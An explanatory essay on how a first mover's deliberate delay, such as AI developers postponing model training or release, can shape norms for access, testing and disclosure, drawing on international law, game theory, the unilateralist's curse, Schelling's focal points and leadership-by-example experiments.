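# Deliberate delay by a first mover to shape norms for access, testing and disclosure

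## What it means to delay in order to set a norm

A company, laboratory or government that could be the first to use, test or publish something powerful sometimes chooses to wait. Often it does so only because it fears the consequences or has work left to do. Sometimes it also wants to influence those who will later face the same choice, so it announces the terms on which it will go ahead and hopes that others will come to regard them as normal. Nuclear physicists, geneticists and software-security researchers have tried this, and AI developers have done so since 2019.

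Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, provided a recent example on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety fell short by January (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI). The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new model to improve future ones, and it wants other companies to slow down too (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that carried the announcement, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law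 on advanced AI and presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards following them.

### How waiting can set a precedent

Delay is an odd way to set a precedent, because a precedent is usually something somebody did. A company that does not start training a model in November has, on the face of it, done nothing. Nearly every other company also did not start training a large AI model that month, and nobody draws a lesson from their inaction.

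International lawyers have long dealt with the same difficulty, because customary law (the law that grows out of what states do, without a treaty) includes duties to refrain from things. The United Nations' International Law Commission addressed it in its 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. In the commission's view, inaction can count as state practice only if the state is conscious of refraining, and nobody may simply assume that it is. Other states must also know about the practice. Even then, the meaning of the inaction may be unclear, and a 2015 United Nations report calls such a case an "ambiguous omission". Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered the argument that decades without a nuclear attack amounted to a legal rule against one. The court declined to find such a rule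 because states disagreed deeply about what the abstention meant.

An actor that wants its delay to set a norm therefore has to state the conditions under which it will move, so that others can copy them. A rival can imitate a 14-day gap between finishing a model and putting it to work on its successor, or a rule that training starts only after a review of safety progress, but it cannot usefully imitate a pair of dates such as "November to January". The act that ends the wait matters as much as the wait itself. If the first actor never moves, it sets an example of refusal, which is of little help to someone who intends to go ahead and wants to know how. If it moves without having met its own conditions, others may conclude that such conditions are negotiable.

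Some conditions for release are also easier for followers to adopt than others. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a paper on how to publish research that others could misuse, lists several ways to time a release. A researcher can fix a date in advance, reassess the risks on a schedule, such as every two months, or release stronger versions step by step. A follower could adopt any of these rules unchanged. The paper also lists waiting for an outside event, such as someone else replicating the work. That may be sensible for an individual researcher, but it lets the least patient rival set the date, and if rivals adopted the same rule, they would all be waiting for someone else to go first.

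### The basic terms

The *first mover* is the first actor able to take a step, whether or not it takes it. Business writers usually mean the firm that enters a market first, which would exclude anyone who holds back. A *follower* can take the same step later and sees what the first mover did. Ability is part of the definition because a landlocked state's restraint at sea proves little, as does a promise about frontier AI from a firm with no prospect of building any. Similarly, when the International Law Commission discusses how widespread a practice must be, it asks for the participation of states that had an opportunity to apply the rule.

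A *norm* is a practice that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. People can follow a habit without that second belief. AI companies tend to number their models in sequence, for example, but no one would reproach a company for stopping. A practice must meet a stricter test to become law. The International Law Commission mentions the red carpet for visiting heads of state as a mere courtesy, which creates no legal duty however regularly governments provide it. Omitting it would still cause offence, so the red carpet is a norm in the sense used here.

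A *precedent* is an earlier act that later actors treat as a guide or a standard. One precedent does not make a norm, and a follower who dislikes it can usually argue that its own situation is different. A developer of a small model may say, perhaps rightly, that a rule for the largest models has no bearing on its work. Courts also have to judge whether a precedent is similar enough to apply. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, looked for precedents "offering a close analogy" to the dispute before it.

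*Norm-setting delay* means putting off one's own action, despite losing something by waiting, partly so that others will adopt the conditions under which one finally acts. The definition includes "partly" because hardly anyone delays for this reason alone.

### Access, testing and disclosure

First movers use delay to try to set norms for access (who may use the thing and when), testing (what someone must check beforehand) and disclosure (what the first mover reveals, to whom and when).

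A norm for access covers who gets a system as well as when. In April 2026 Anthropic made a *restricted release* of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave the model to a chosen group of technology partners and withheld it from the public. *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI adoption, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less careful actors had similar capabilities. In a *staged release* the developer publishes a system in steps, with time between them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, gives two uses for this time, watching for malicious use and researching possible harms. There is no standard interval, though such research generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. The survey also includes a staged release that failed because the developer couldn't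 prevent a leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the model's parameters, and the parameters leaked after 12 days.

For testing, the important details are which dangers the developer looks for and what results would make it delay. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. It slowed development until it had done more testing and had the right safeguards in place, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's preparedness framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, required this. Another developer could adopt the threshold or the tests without building a model like Astra.

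Computer security has a well-established norm called *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells the maker in private, then publishes after a fixed time or once a fix exists. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the Partnership on AI recommended that AI researchers learn from fields with such experience, but warned that even those fields have not entirely solved the problem.

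A first mover can be strict about one of the three norms (access, testing and disclosure) and generous about another. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Some developers do the reverse, letting anyone download a model while saying almost nothing about how they tested it. Saying that a follower "copied the delay" is therefore unclear without specifying which part it copied.

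### Other reasons for waiting

Many delays have nothing to do with norms, most often because the product is simply unfinished. A developer whose model does not yet work has no step to put off. These delays can be hard to distinguish from ones meant to set a norm. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic planned to use its extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect its models against theft. Although this resembles ordinary unfinished work, the company could have trained the model first and done the security work afterwards. By choosing the other order, it made the work a condition that a rival could adopt.

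An actor may also wait in order to learn more. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the team needed more time for safety tests and did not know how long they would take. The company's head of research, Aidan Clark, added that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was out, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The law professor Rebecca Crootof, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), uses the term "Pandora's Box problem" for the fact that researchers can always publish later but cannot take back what they have published. This is a good reason to wait even for an actor with no rivals and no audience. If an actor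 would have waited just as long with nobody watching, it was waiting to learn rather than trying to set a norm. An actor can also do both, since what it learns may become the test that it recommends to others.

Secrecy for advantage is the hardest of the look-alikes to identify, because an actor who practises it has every reason to describe it as responsibility. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also warns that companies could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole to suppress findings that hurt their interests, and that people could exaggerate the dangers of work by marginalised researchers to stop it. Crootof responds that a developer can withhold a system while being open about what it can do and why it is being withheld, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This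 helps, but outsiders who cannot examine the system still depend heavily on the developer's own account of it.

Withholding a system may also delay some actors more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, treats delay as a separate quantity for each actor. An attacker who can switch to another system loses little when one developer withholds its own, while a small competitor or an independent researcher may lose a great deal. Where this happens, the safety argument for withholding is weak, even if the developer sincerely believes it.

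A pause imposed by law is the easiest to recognise, because whoever stops on a regulator's order is obeying a rule that already exists. The International Law Commission reasons similarly about treaties. A state that follows a treaty because it is bound to does not thereby show that it accepts a wider custom, but following treaty provisions that do not bind it may well be evidence of acceptance. Anthropic's position in November 2026 resembled this second situation, as Amodei was taking steps towards a law that he had only just proposed. A company's own written policy, such as the one OpenAI applied to Astra, lies somewhere between, because it constrains the company but the company can rewrite it.

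### Judging a case when motives are mixed

Anthropic's delay shows how hard it usually is to determine a company's motives. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". On the day of the announcement, the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by 15.9%. Nolan (2026) added in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. The company quite possibly gave up some of its lead, gained in reputation and also believed in what it was doing. The rise in the share price does not settle the matter, since it reflects everything investors heard that day and does not directly measure lost revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has often criticised the company, wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment,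 sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

What a first mover said at the time is better evidence of why it delayed than guesses about its character. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on GPT-2, OpenAI linked the model's staged release to the Partnership on AI's work on publication norms and said it hoped the experience would help others. Because the report appeared in the same year as the release, it is better evidence than a recollection from years later, though some of the partnership's members were by then already trying out processes built on that work. Insincere statements are easy to make, so what the first mover gave up by delaying matters too. A sacrifice too great for someone who did not mean it is a *costly signal*, and rivals have more reason to believe it than a press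 release. Sacrifices are harder to establish than statements, because often only the first mover knows when it would otherwise have acted.

The same six questions apply to every case, from nuclear fission to the AI pauses of 2026:

1. What exactly did the first mover put off? The comparison is with what it would normally have done, which may not have been full openness: as *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out, AI researchers often do not choose the most open form of publication anyway.
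2. What did the delay cost, and did the first mover bear the cost itself or pass it on to users and other researchers?
3. Which rivals could have gone ahead regardless, and how soon?
4. What condition did the first mover state for ending the delay, and did it keep to it?
5. Who followed, and did they adopt the conditions because of the first mover or for reasons of their own?
6. Which of the conditions ended up in a written rule, whether a company policy, a professional guideline or a law?

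## When waiting pays: the first mover's decision

A first mover deciding whether to delay has to guess what its rivals will do, since a delay they don't match may give them the lead. It can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out how sure it needs to be that they will match it.

### A game with two developers

In this example, two developers have similar systems, and each can release now or wait and test. In each cell below, the first number is the first mover's payoff and the second is its rival's.

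| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| First mover waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First mover releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented. Both developers do best if both wait, because they then sell tested products and neither falls behind the other. If only one releases, it wins the market with an untested system and gets 3, while the developer that waited gets nothing. If both release, they share a market for untested systems.

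Suppose the two developers must choose at the same time, and one thinks the other will wait with probability q. Its expected payoff from waiting is 4q, because it gets 4 if the other waits and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff from releasing is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Waiting is better only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means q must exceed 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to wait or release will therefore release, even though it would much prefer that both wait.

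Now suppose the first mover chooses first, in public. If it waits, the rival can get 4 by waiting or 3 by releasing, so the rival waits. If it releases, the rival can get 0 by waiting or 2 by releasing, so the rival releases. The first mover is therefore choosing between 4 and 2, and a visible delay secures 4 for each. It also has no reason to abandon the delay later, because releasing while the rival waits would reduce its payoff from 4 to 3. Going first in public helps even if the rival is unpredictable. Waiting is then worth 4 times the probability that the rival also waits, and releasing is worth a fairly safe 2, so waiting is better if that probability is above 1/2, instead of 2/3.

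A delay that the rival cannot see, however, has no more effect than waiting in the game with simultaneous moves.

The result also depends heavily on the payoff to the lone releaser. If it rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because customers rarely switch products, a rival that sees the first mover waiting will release, since 5 is better than the 4 it would get by also waiting. That leaves the first mover with 0. A first mover that foresees this will release too, and both end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by releasing whatever the other does, so a public delay doesn't change the outcome.

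The delay works again only if releasing early reduces the rival's payoff by more than 1, through blame, lost customers or penalties, leaving it with less than the 4 it gets by waiting. The first mover must face a similar loss, because it too could now gain by persuading its rival to wait and then releasing. A company may therefore benefit from making a promise that critics can hold against it.

### The break-even rule

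In practice a first mover rarely knows how followers will respond. It can still compare the expected gain from a delay with the cost. Delay pays when

(p1 − p0) × B + D > C

Here p1 is the chance that followers adopt the practice if the first mover delays, and p0 is the chance that they adopt it without the delay. B is the value of the norm to the first mover, D is the direct benefit of waiting (such as finding a dangerous flaw in time) and C is what the first mover loses by delaying.

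If B is 40, D is 2 and C is 10, the direct benefit covers 2 of the 10, and the expected benefit from the norm has to cover the other 8. Since 8 is a fifth of 40, the delay must raise the chance of adoption by more than 20 percentage points. If C were 30, the delay would have to raise it by more than 70 points, and if C were 42 or more, no increase would be enough. If D exceeds C, the actor should wait even if the delay has no effect on adoption.

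The two-developer game is a special case of this rule. When the lone releaser gets 3, a rival that sees a release will certainly not wait, so p0 is 0. By waiting, the first mover gives up the 2 it would get by releasing, so C is 2. If it waits, it gets 4 if the rival also waits and 0 otherwise, so B is 4. With no separate direct benefit, waiting is the better choice only if p1 exceeds 1/2, as before.

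First movers are more likely to misjudge p0, the chance that followers would adopt the practice anyway, than any other number in the test. If p0 were 90%, a delay could add at most 10 percentage points and would fail the test in the example, however widely the practice later spread. A delay also achieves little if followers are determined to go ahead. It is most likely to work when followers are undecided.

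The rule describes the first mover's own interest, which may differ from everyone else's. Waiting may leave customers without a useful product, but C includes their loss only if the company cares about it. A norm that prevents accidents across a whole industry may also be worth far more to the public than to the company that delayed to establish it. In that case, companies acting only for profit would delay too seldom. The rule also requires an estimate of B, and anyone who already wants to delay can justify delaying by choosing a high one.

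### Many rivals and the unilateralist's curse

The chance that every rival holds back falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead while the first mover waits. The probability that none does is 0.9², or 0.81, with two rivals and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, with ten. For ten rivals to match the 0.81 figure, each could have only about a 2% chance of going ahead.

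If a single early release is enough to ruin the norm, p1 cannot exceed these figures. With ten rivals, the 20-point increase in the example is still possible if p0 is below 0.15. With sixteen, the chance that all of them wait is about 0.19, so the delay cannot be worthwhile. This is probably too pessimistic for some cases, since a norm can survive a breach that everyone condemns. Rivals' decisions are also not independent. If rivals face the same customers and read the same safety research, they are more likely to wait together, but one early release may also prompt several more.

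The 10% could reflect honest mistakes rather than greed or recklessness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all care only about the common good. Each can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with some error. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates its value badly enough for it to go ahead. When each of N people has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the rivals above. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of the action is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go wrong about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is almost exactly 50%, and with five it is 58%.

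This is known as the *unilateralist's curse*. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not.

The curse makes the penalties in the two-developer game look less adequate. A rival that expects to do great good by releasing may accept a lot of blame. Information might change its mind, so a first mover that explains what worried it in testing may achieve more than one that only announces a delay. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the information is not always possible, because it may itself be dangerous. They also show that a rational agent can allow for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what would follow if it were the most optimistic member of the group. In their example, where true values also follow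 a bell curve around zero, a single agent should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

People could also agree to follow a rule even when they privately disagree with it. The 2013 working paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) gives the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide, which would work surprisingly well because it removes the advantage of the most optimistic. More seriously, it suggests deferring to existing laws or customs that prevent people from acting alone, and mentions a group of scientific journals that had agreed to screen papers for potential misuse. A first mover's conditions could serve the same purpose if others accepted them, but they should not give every rival a veto. The paper notes that the curse then works in reverse, with the most pessimistic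 member blocking things worth doing.

Critics doubt how far the unilateralist's curse extends. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a problem for all agents, when rational ones can correct for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. These objections leave the arithmetic intact, but they mean that a first mover should not assume that a rival who goes ahead has made a mistake, because the first mover's own estimate may be the wrong one.

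### Pre-emption and the value of waiting

Rivals can also rush when they agree completely about the facts. In *pre-emption*, an actor moves early for fear that another will move first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed this for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Suppose the technology gets cheaper every year, so two firms would both rather adopt it late, but the first to adopt earns extra profits until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt in year ten, the other can do better by adopting just before, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. This continues until adoption is so early, and so expensive, that leading is worth no more than following.

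The race is avoidable if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms adopting late is then also an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing its plan alone. The lone releaser's payoffs of 3 and 5 in the earlier game illustrate the difference between a small gain and a large one. A first mover that wants others to wait should therefore consider how much they could win by getting ahead, as well as how responsible they are.

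Uncertainty, however, favors waiting. When someone can postpone a decision, cannot easily undo it and expects to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value that economists call the *option value* of waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment (1991)* applies the idea to business investment, which firms often cannot reverse but can put off until they have better information. The standard treatment is a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* cites that book for the view that, under uncertainty, the usual rule of investing whenever expected benefits exceed costs suits a postponable decision only if the investment is reversible. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest (1982)*, it was sometimes best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs, even with ordinary assumptions.

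Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that releasing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −6 if it is harmful. Releasing it now has an expected value of 2, so a developer following the usual rule would go ahead. If the developer can test the system perfectly first, it will release the system only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 5. Waiting therefore adds 3, minus any loss from the delay. In the break-even rule, this gain is part of D, as is any value the first mover places on giving defenders a head start. The option to wait is worth much less for a hosted system that the developer can switch off at the first sign of trouble than for open weights.

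A rival that releases first can destroy this value. If the developer that waited would then get nothing, the 5 must be multiplied by the chance that no rival releases first, and waiting is better only if that chance exceeds 40%. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of releasing first, the developer should wait if it has eight rivals and release at once if it has nine.

### Two models of AI release

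Two economic papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models a race between two identical firms that each choose only when to release. The paper is a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete" and has not been peer reviewed. In the model, a system's quality improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm it does to society falls as quality rises. The first firm to release takes more than half of the market.

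In Qi's main numerical example, the leader gets 70%. A firm with no competitor would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, and the best time for society is 2.64. Competition brings the release forward to 0.38, when the system has reached about 32% of its eventual quality by the example's formula, compared with 93% at the best time. Most of the gap comes from pre-emption, since a monopolist that ignored the harm to society entirely would still release close to the best time.

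This makes agreed delays look attractive. Qi finds that promises have no effect if firms can break them freely, but that credible promises can move the release to 2.40 and achieve almost all of the possible gain in welfare. However, a firm that released just before the agreed date would get 70% of the market instead of 50%, which would raise its payoff by two fifths. A promise is credible only if the punishment for breaking it outweighs this gain, just as the punishment had to exceed 1 in the two-developer game. Qi assumes such a punishment exists and does not explain who would impose it.

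Some of the preprint's other results are less secure, including Qi's conclusion that both firms release together at 0.38, for which Qi cites the bunching of real AI releases. Under the preprint's own payoffs, a firm that expected its rival to release at 0.38 would earn about 0.15 by releasing then too and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. The more natural outcome is one early release and one late one, with the first still far too early.

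Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period backfires, but the proof does not support this. Qi argues that if firms must stop improving a system once they announce that it is ready, they will announce earlier to keep their place and release worse systems. An equal wait for everyone, however, reduces the value of leading and of following in the same proportion, so firms should announce when they would have anyway and release the same system later. A fixed wait still does not improve a system that its developer may not change, so a first mover that wants better systems might do more good by promoting a standard that systems must meet than by promoting a waiting period. Qi finds that such a standard would produce the best outcome if set at the right level.

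A more basic difficulty is that Qi's model assumes better systems are safer. This assumption suits faults such as unreliable answers, but not a system that is dangerous because it is good at something, such as breaking into computers. Further development could make such a system more harmful. The value of waiting then depends on what others do with the time, which the model leaves out.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) treat waiting as a way to learn. Their model has two firms and two periods, and each firm's technology may be unsafe. A firm that launches an unsafe technology causes a disaster and pays for part of the damage. Everyone then knows the technology is unsafe, and the firm can withdraw the product before the second period. A firm that waits can run a private test, which never flags a safe technology as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. The two firms'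 risks may be correlated, because AI companies tend to build their systems in similar ways. If the first firm's product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

In the simplest version, tests are perfect, so an early launch teaches the firms nothing they could not learn safely. In the cases Choi and colleagues study, it also loses money on average in the first period. The firms would earn the most in total by waiting, but whether they wait depends on how much of the market the leader keeps. Suppose that both technologies are safe or both unsafe, that the chance of their being unsafe is 55%, and that a disaster costs a firm as much as a safe product earns in one period. Launching alone in the first period then loses 0.10 of that amount on average. If the leader keeps 80% of the market, getting in first is worth 0.135, which more than covers the loss,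 and both firms launch regardless of what they expect the other to do. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

If the leader keeps only 65%, getting in first is worth about 0.07. That is too little to justify launching alone, but enough to justify launching alongside the other firm, because the two then share the market and each loses only 0.05 in the first period. The firms may therefore both launch or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in the original two-developer game. The paper attributes a joint launch here to "fear of missing out". It does not consider a visible delay, but one could help in this situation, because a firm that knew its rival would sit out the first period would prefer to wait too. At 60%, the firms wait even without a visible delay.

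Correlated risks make a race more likely, because the leader's advantage matters only if the follower's product also turns out to be safe. If the risks are independent and the leader keeps 80%, the value of moving first falls from 0.135 to about 0.06, and a race is no longer inevitable.

Weak tests can lead to the opposite problem when risks are closely correlated. A firm can then learn about its own technology by watching its rival's launch, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. Suppose both technologies are unsafe with a probability of 59%, tests catch 80% of unsafe ones, and the leader keeps 60% of the market. Two firms acting together would expect to earn 0.23 by launching early and 0.20 by waiting, but if they act separately, neither launches. An observer could easily mistake this delay for restraint or for the success of a norm.

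"Too little entry" here means too little for the firms' joint profits. If a disaster does enough harm to the public, society may be better off when both firms wait. In the example just given, ignoring any benefit to consumers, this happens once the total harm is about 10% more than the firm has to pay. When the authors weight the two periods equally and set the cost of a disaster to the firm equal to the profit from a safe product, rising risk first produces races and then too little entry. Above a risk of about 73%, neither firm launches early, with or without competition.

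The two papers disagree about open-weight models. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for them, because cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of being first and so the temptation to race. Qi expects the leader to hurry if a slower firm might release an open model, so that it can profit before its market loses value. Both effects are plausible, and neither paper measures which is larger. The effect of adding rivals is also uncertain. In Qi's model, each additional firm brings release forward, but Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, showed that intuitions about pre-emption that hold for two players can fail with more.

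Followers do not copy practices in either model. Qi's firms can bind themselves to dates, and the firms in Choi and colleagues' model can learn from a rival's launch whether a technology is safe, but no firm comes to regard a test or a waiting period as something a responsible developer ought to do. Neither model addresses whether a delay convincingly signals the first mover's sincerity. The models help in assessing what the first mover loses by waiting and its temptation to go ahead, but they provide no estimate of p1 − p0, the difference that its example makes.

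## How one actor's practice becomes what is expected of others

Unless a delay's direct benefits justify it, it is worthwhile only if it changes what followers do. Followers may treat the first mover's terms as a convenient point of agreement, or as evidence that a danger is real. They may also start to expect criticism if they act differently. These processes can reinforce one another, but they work under different conditions, so a first mover that relies on the wrong one may delay without influencing followers.

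### Focal points and precedents

Sometimes followers already want to do the same as everyone else and only need to know what that is. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was obviously better than the alternatives, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. His respondents lived in New Haven, whose trains arrived at Grand Central, so their answers show that focal points depend on shared experience.

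A first mover's terms can become a focal point because nobody else has published any. If several developers would accept any waiting period between one week and two months, and one of them has announced 14 days, the others can settle on 14 days without negotiating. The first mover may well have picked a figure that suits its own schedule, but rivals may still accept it because arguing over the number could leave them with no agreement. But a focal point gives a developer no reason to wait if it would rather release without waiting, regardless of what the others do.

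In *Convention* (1969) the philosopher David Lewis explained how a solution persists once people have found it. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both speakers wanted to resume the call, but if both rang they would find the line busy, and if both waited they would not be reconnected. Once people knew that the original caller had rung back in the past, they expected the original caller to do so again. Lewis treats precedent as one source of focal points, because the solution people used last time stands out from the rest. Each use then adds another precedent. The result is a *convention*, in which nearly everyone conforms, expects others to conform and prefers to conform as long as others do. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on.

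A follower can dismiss a precedent by arguing that its own case is different, which is harder to do when the two cases are obviously alike. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a study of how norms spread among states, quotes the economist Robert Sugden's view that the conventions most open to analogy are best able to spread. One of its examples is the prohibition on chemical weapons, which gained support from its association with an older prohibition on poison.

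### How a few early choices can decide the outcome

Lewis left open which of several possible conventions a group would adopt. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that people who reason very little can settle on one by looking at fragments of the past. In his model, known as adaptive play, members of a large population repeatedly play a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. The process runs as follows:

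1. Chance selects two players.
2. Each looks at a random sample of recent choices, such as ten of the last thirty. Older choices have dropped out of the record.
3. Each assumes that the other will behave as people did in the sample, and picks the best reply.
4. Now and then a player makes a mistake and picks at random.
5. The new choices join the record, and chance selects another pair.

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that the record is a mixture of waiting and releasing. If the next few players happen to draw samples full of waiting, they wait too, which makes waiting more common in the record and in later samples. Eventually the record may contain only waiting, and then no player will see a reason to release. The same mixed record could have led everyone to release if those first few players had drawn different samples.

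Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model that mistakes keep a group from staying in one convention forever. But Young found that when mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time in one particular convention. In a game with two players and two options, this is the convention that takes more mistakes to overturn, which may not be the best one for everybody.

In the two-developer game from the previous section, for example, a developer waits only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above two thirds, so with samples of ten it needs to see at least seven waits. If everyone has been waiting, four mistaken releases in a sample are enough to make the next player release, but if everyone has been releasing, it takes seven mistaken waits to make the next player wait. Mistakes are rare, so seven in one sample are far less likely than four. In the long run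 players therefore release nearly all the time, though both would be better off if they waited.

A first mover that deliberately waits in effect adds a helpful "mistake" to the record. This influences a practice much more easily while the practice is new. One delay among ten decisions hardly matters, but if an industry has made only three comparable decisions, the delay is a third of the evidence. In this particular game, though, a follower would wait only if all three decisions were waits.

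The players in Young's model are less sophisticated than companies because they never plan ahead, and new players keep arriving. A handful of rival firms, by contrast, deal with each other repeatedly, and one of them may delay to change what the others expect. The long run in Young's model may also be longer than the period in which a norm would be useful.

### Leading by example

Followers can also learn from what a first mover does. A leader who profits from other people's effort has a reason to exaggerate how worthwhile it is. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asked how such a leader could persuade rational people to follow her voluntarily. One of his answers is that she works first, where the others can see her. If only she knows how much the work will pay, her effort is a costly signal that the project is worthwhile, because she would not have worked on a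 worthless one.

*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) tested this idea on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 18 rounds, a computer paired a leader with a follower, never with the same partner twice in a row. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and the leader always knew the amount.

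At a value of 0 pence neither player should contribute, and at 60 pence both should do so out of self-interest. At 30 pence, contributing costs a player 10 pence on balance but gives the other player 30. A follower who knows only the odds expects an average of 30 pence from contributing and so keeps the 40. If the leader visibly contributes, the follower can rule out 0 and expect 45 pence, the average of 30 and 60, which is more than 40. The leader should contribute even when the value is 30, because the follower will copy her and she will get 60 pence instead of 40.

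The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Followers copied a contribution 80.6% of the time and a refusal 92.2% of the time. When Potters and colleagues repeated the experiment with followers who also knew the value, the leader's example no longer raised total contributions.

| | Follower cannot see leader's choice | Follower sees leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average contributions per session, only leader knows value | 76.75 | 117.25 |
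| Average contributions per session, both know value | 86.50 | 80.75 |
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence, only leader knows value | 15% | 75% |
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence, both know value | 16% | 27% |

Some well-informed followers returned the leader's generosity. At 30 pence, a third of them contributed after the leader had, and none did when she had not. That was exactly enough for a leader to break even on her 10 pence, so she had no financial reason to set an example. Potters and colleagues conclude that examples worked in their experiment mainly by conveying information.

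Meidinger and Villeval also tested Hermalin's theory, in *Leadership in Teams* (2002), but found that leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. Potters and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Meidinger and Villeval's game was more complicated and had several equilibria. *Leadership in Teams* also includes a version in which the leader can give up part of her payoff, and there is some evidence that this sacrifice was a truthful signal. A costly delay resembles that sacrifice at least as closely as it resembles extra effort.

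Competition among a few rival firms differs from the experiment with pairs of students. A follower who kept the 40 pence gained at most 10 pence and took no customers from the leader. The leader had no reason to deceive the follower when contributing was worthless, whereas a company may gain a great deal if its rivals wait for no good reason. Rivals also run their own tests. A first mover's closest competitor, with a similar system and similar results, is more like the fully informed follower, whom the leader's example influenced much less. A delay is therefore probably more informative to newcomers and governments than to a rival that is nearly ready to release its own system.

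### Expecting others to disapprove

Even a follower that has learned nothing from a delay may copy it to avoid disapproval. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two beliefs behind a norm: the *empirical expectation* that enough others follow it, and the *normative expectation* that enough others think one ought to follow it and may punish those who don't.

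Lewis's telephone callers needed only the empirical expectation, a belief about what the other would do, because anyone who broke their convention lost the call. When releasing a system early could win customers, restraint depends more on the expectation of disapproval. If a company delays without explanation, rivals can see that it is waiting, but they may attribute this to caution or marketing. If it also argues that everyone should wait, it addresses the normative expectation, a belief about what others think one should do, though the argument will be unconvincing if others can see most of the industry releasing. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, people dividing money were influenced more by what others had done than by what others thought right when the two conflicted.

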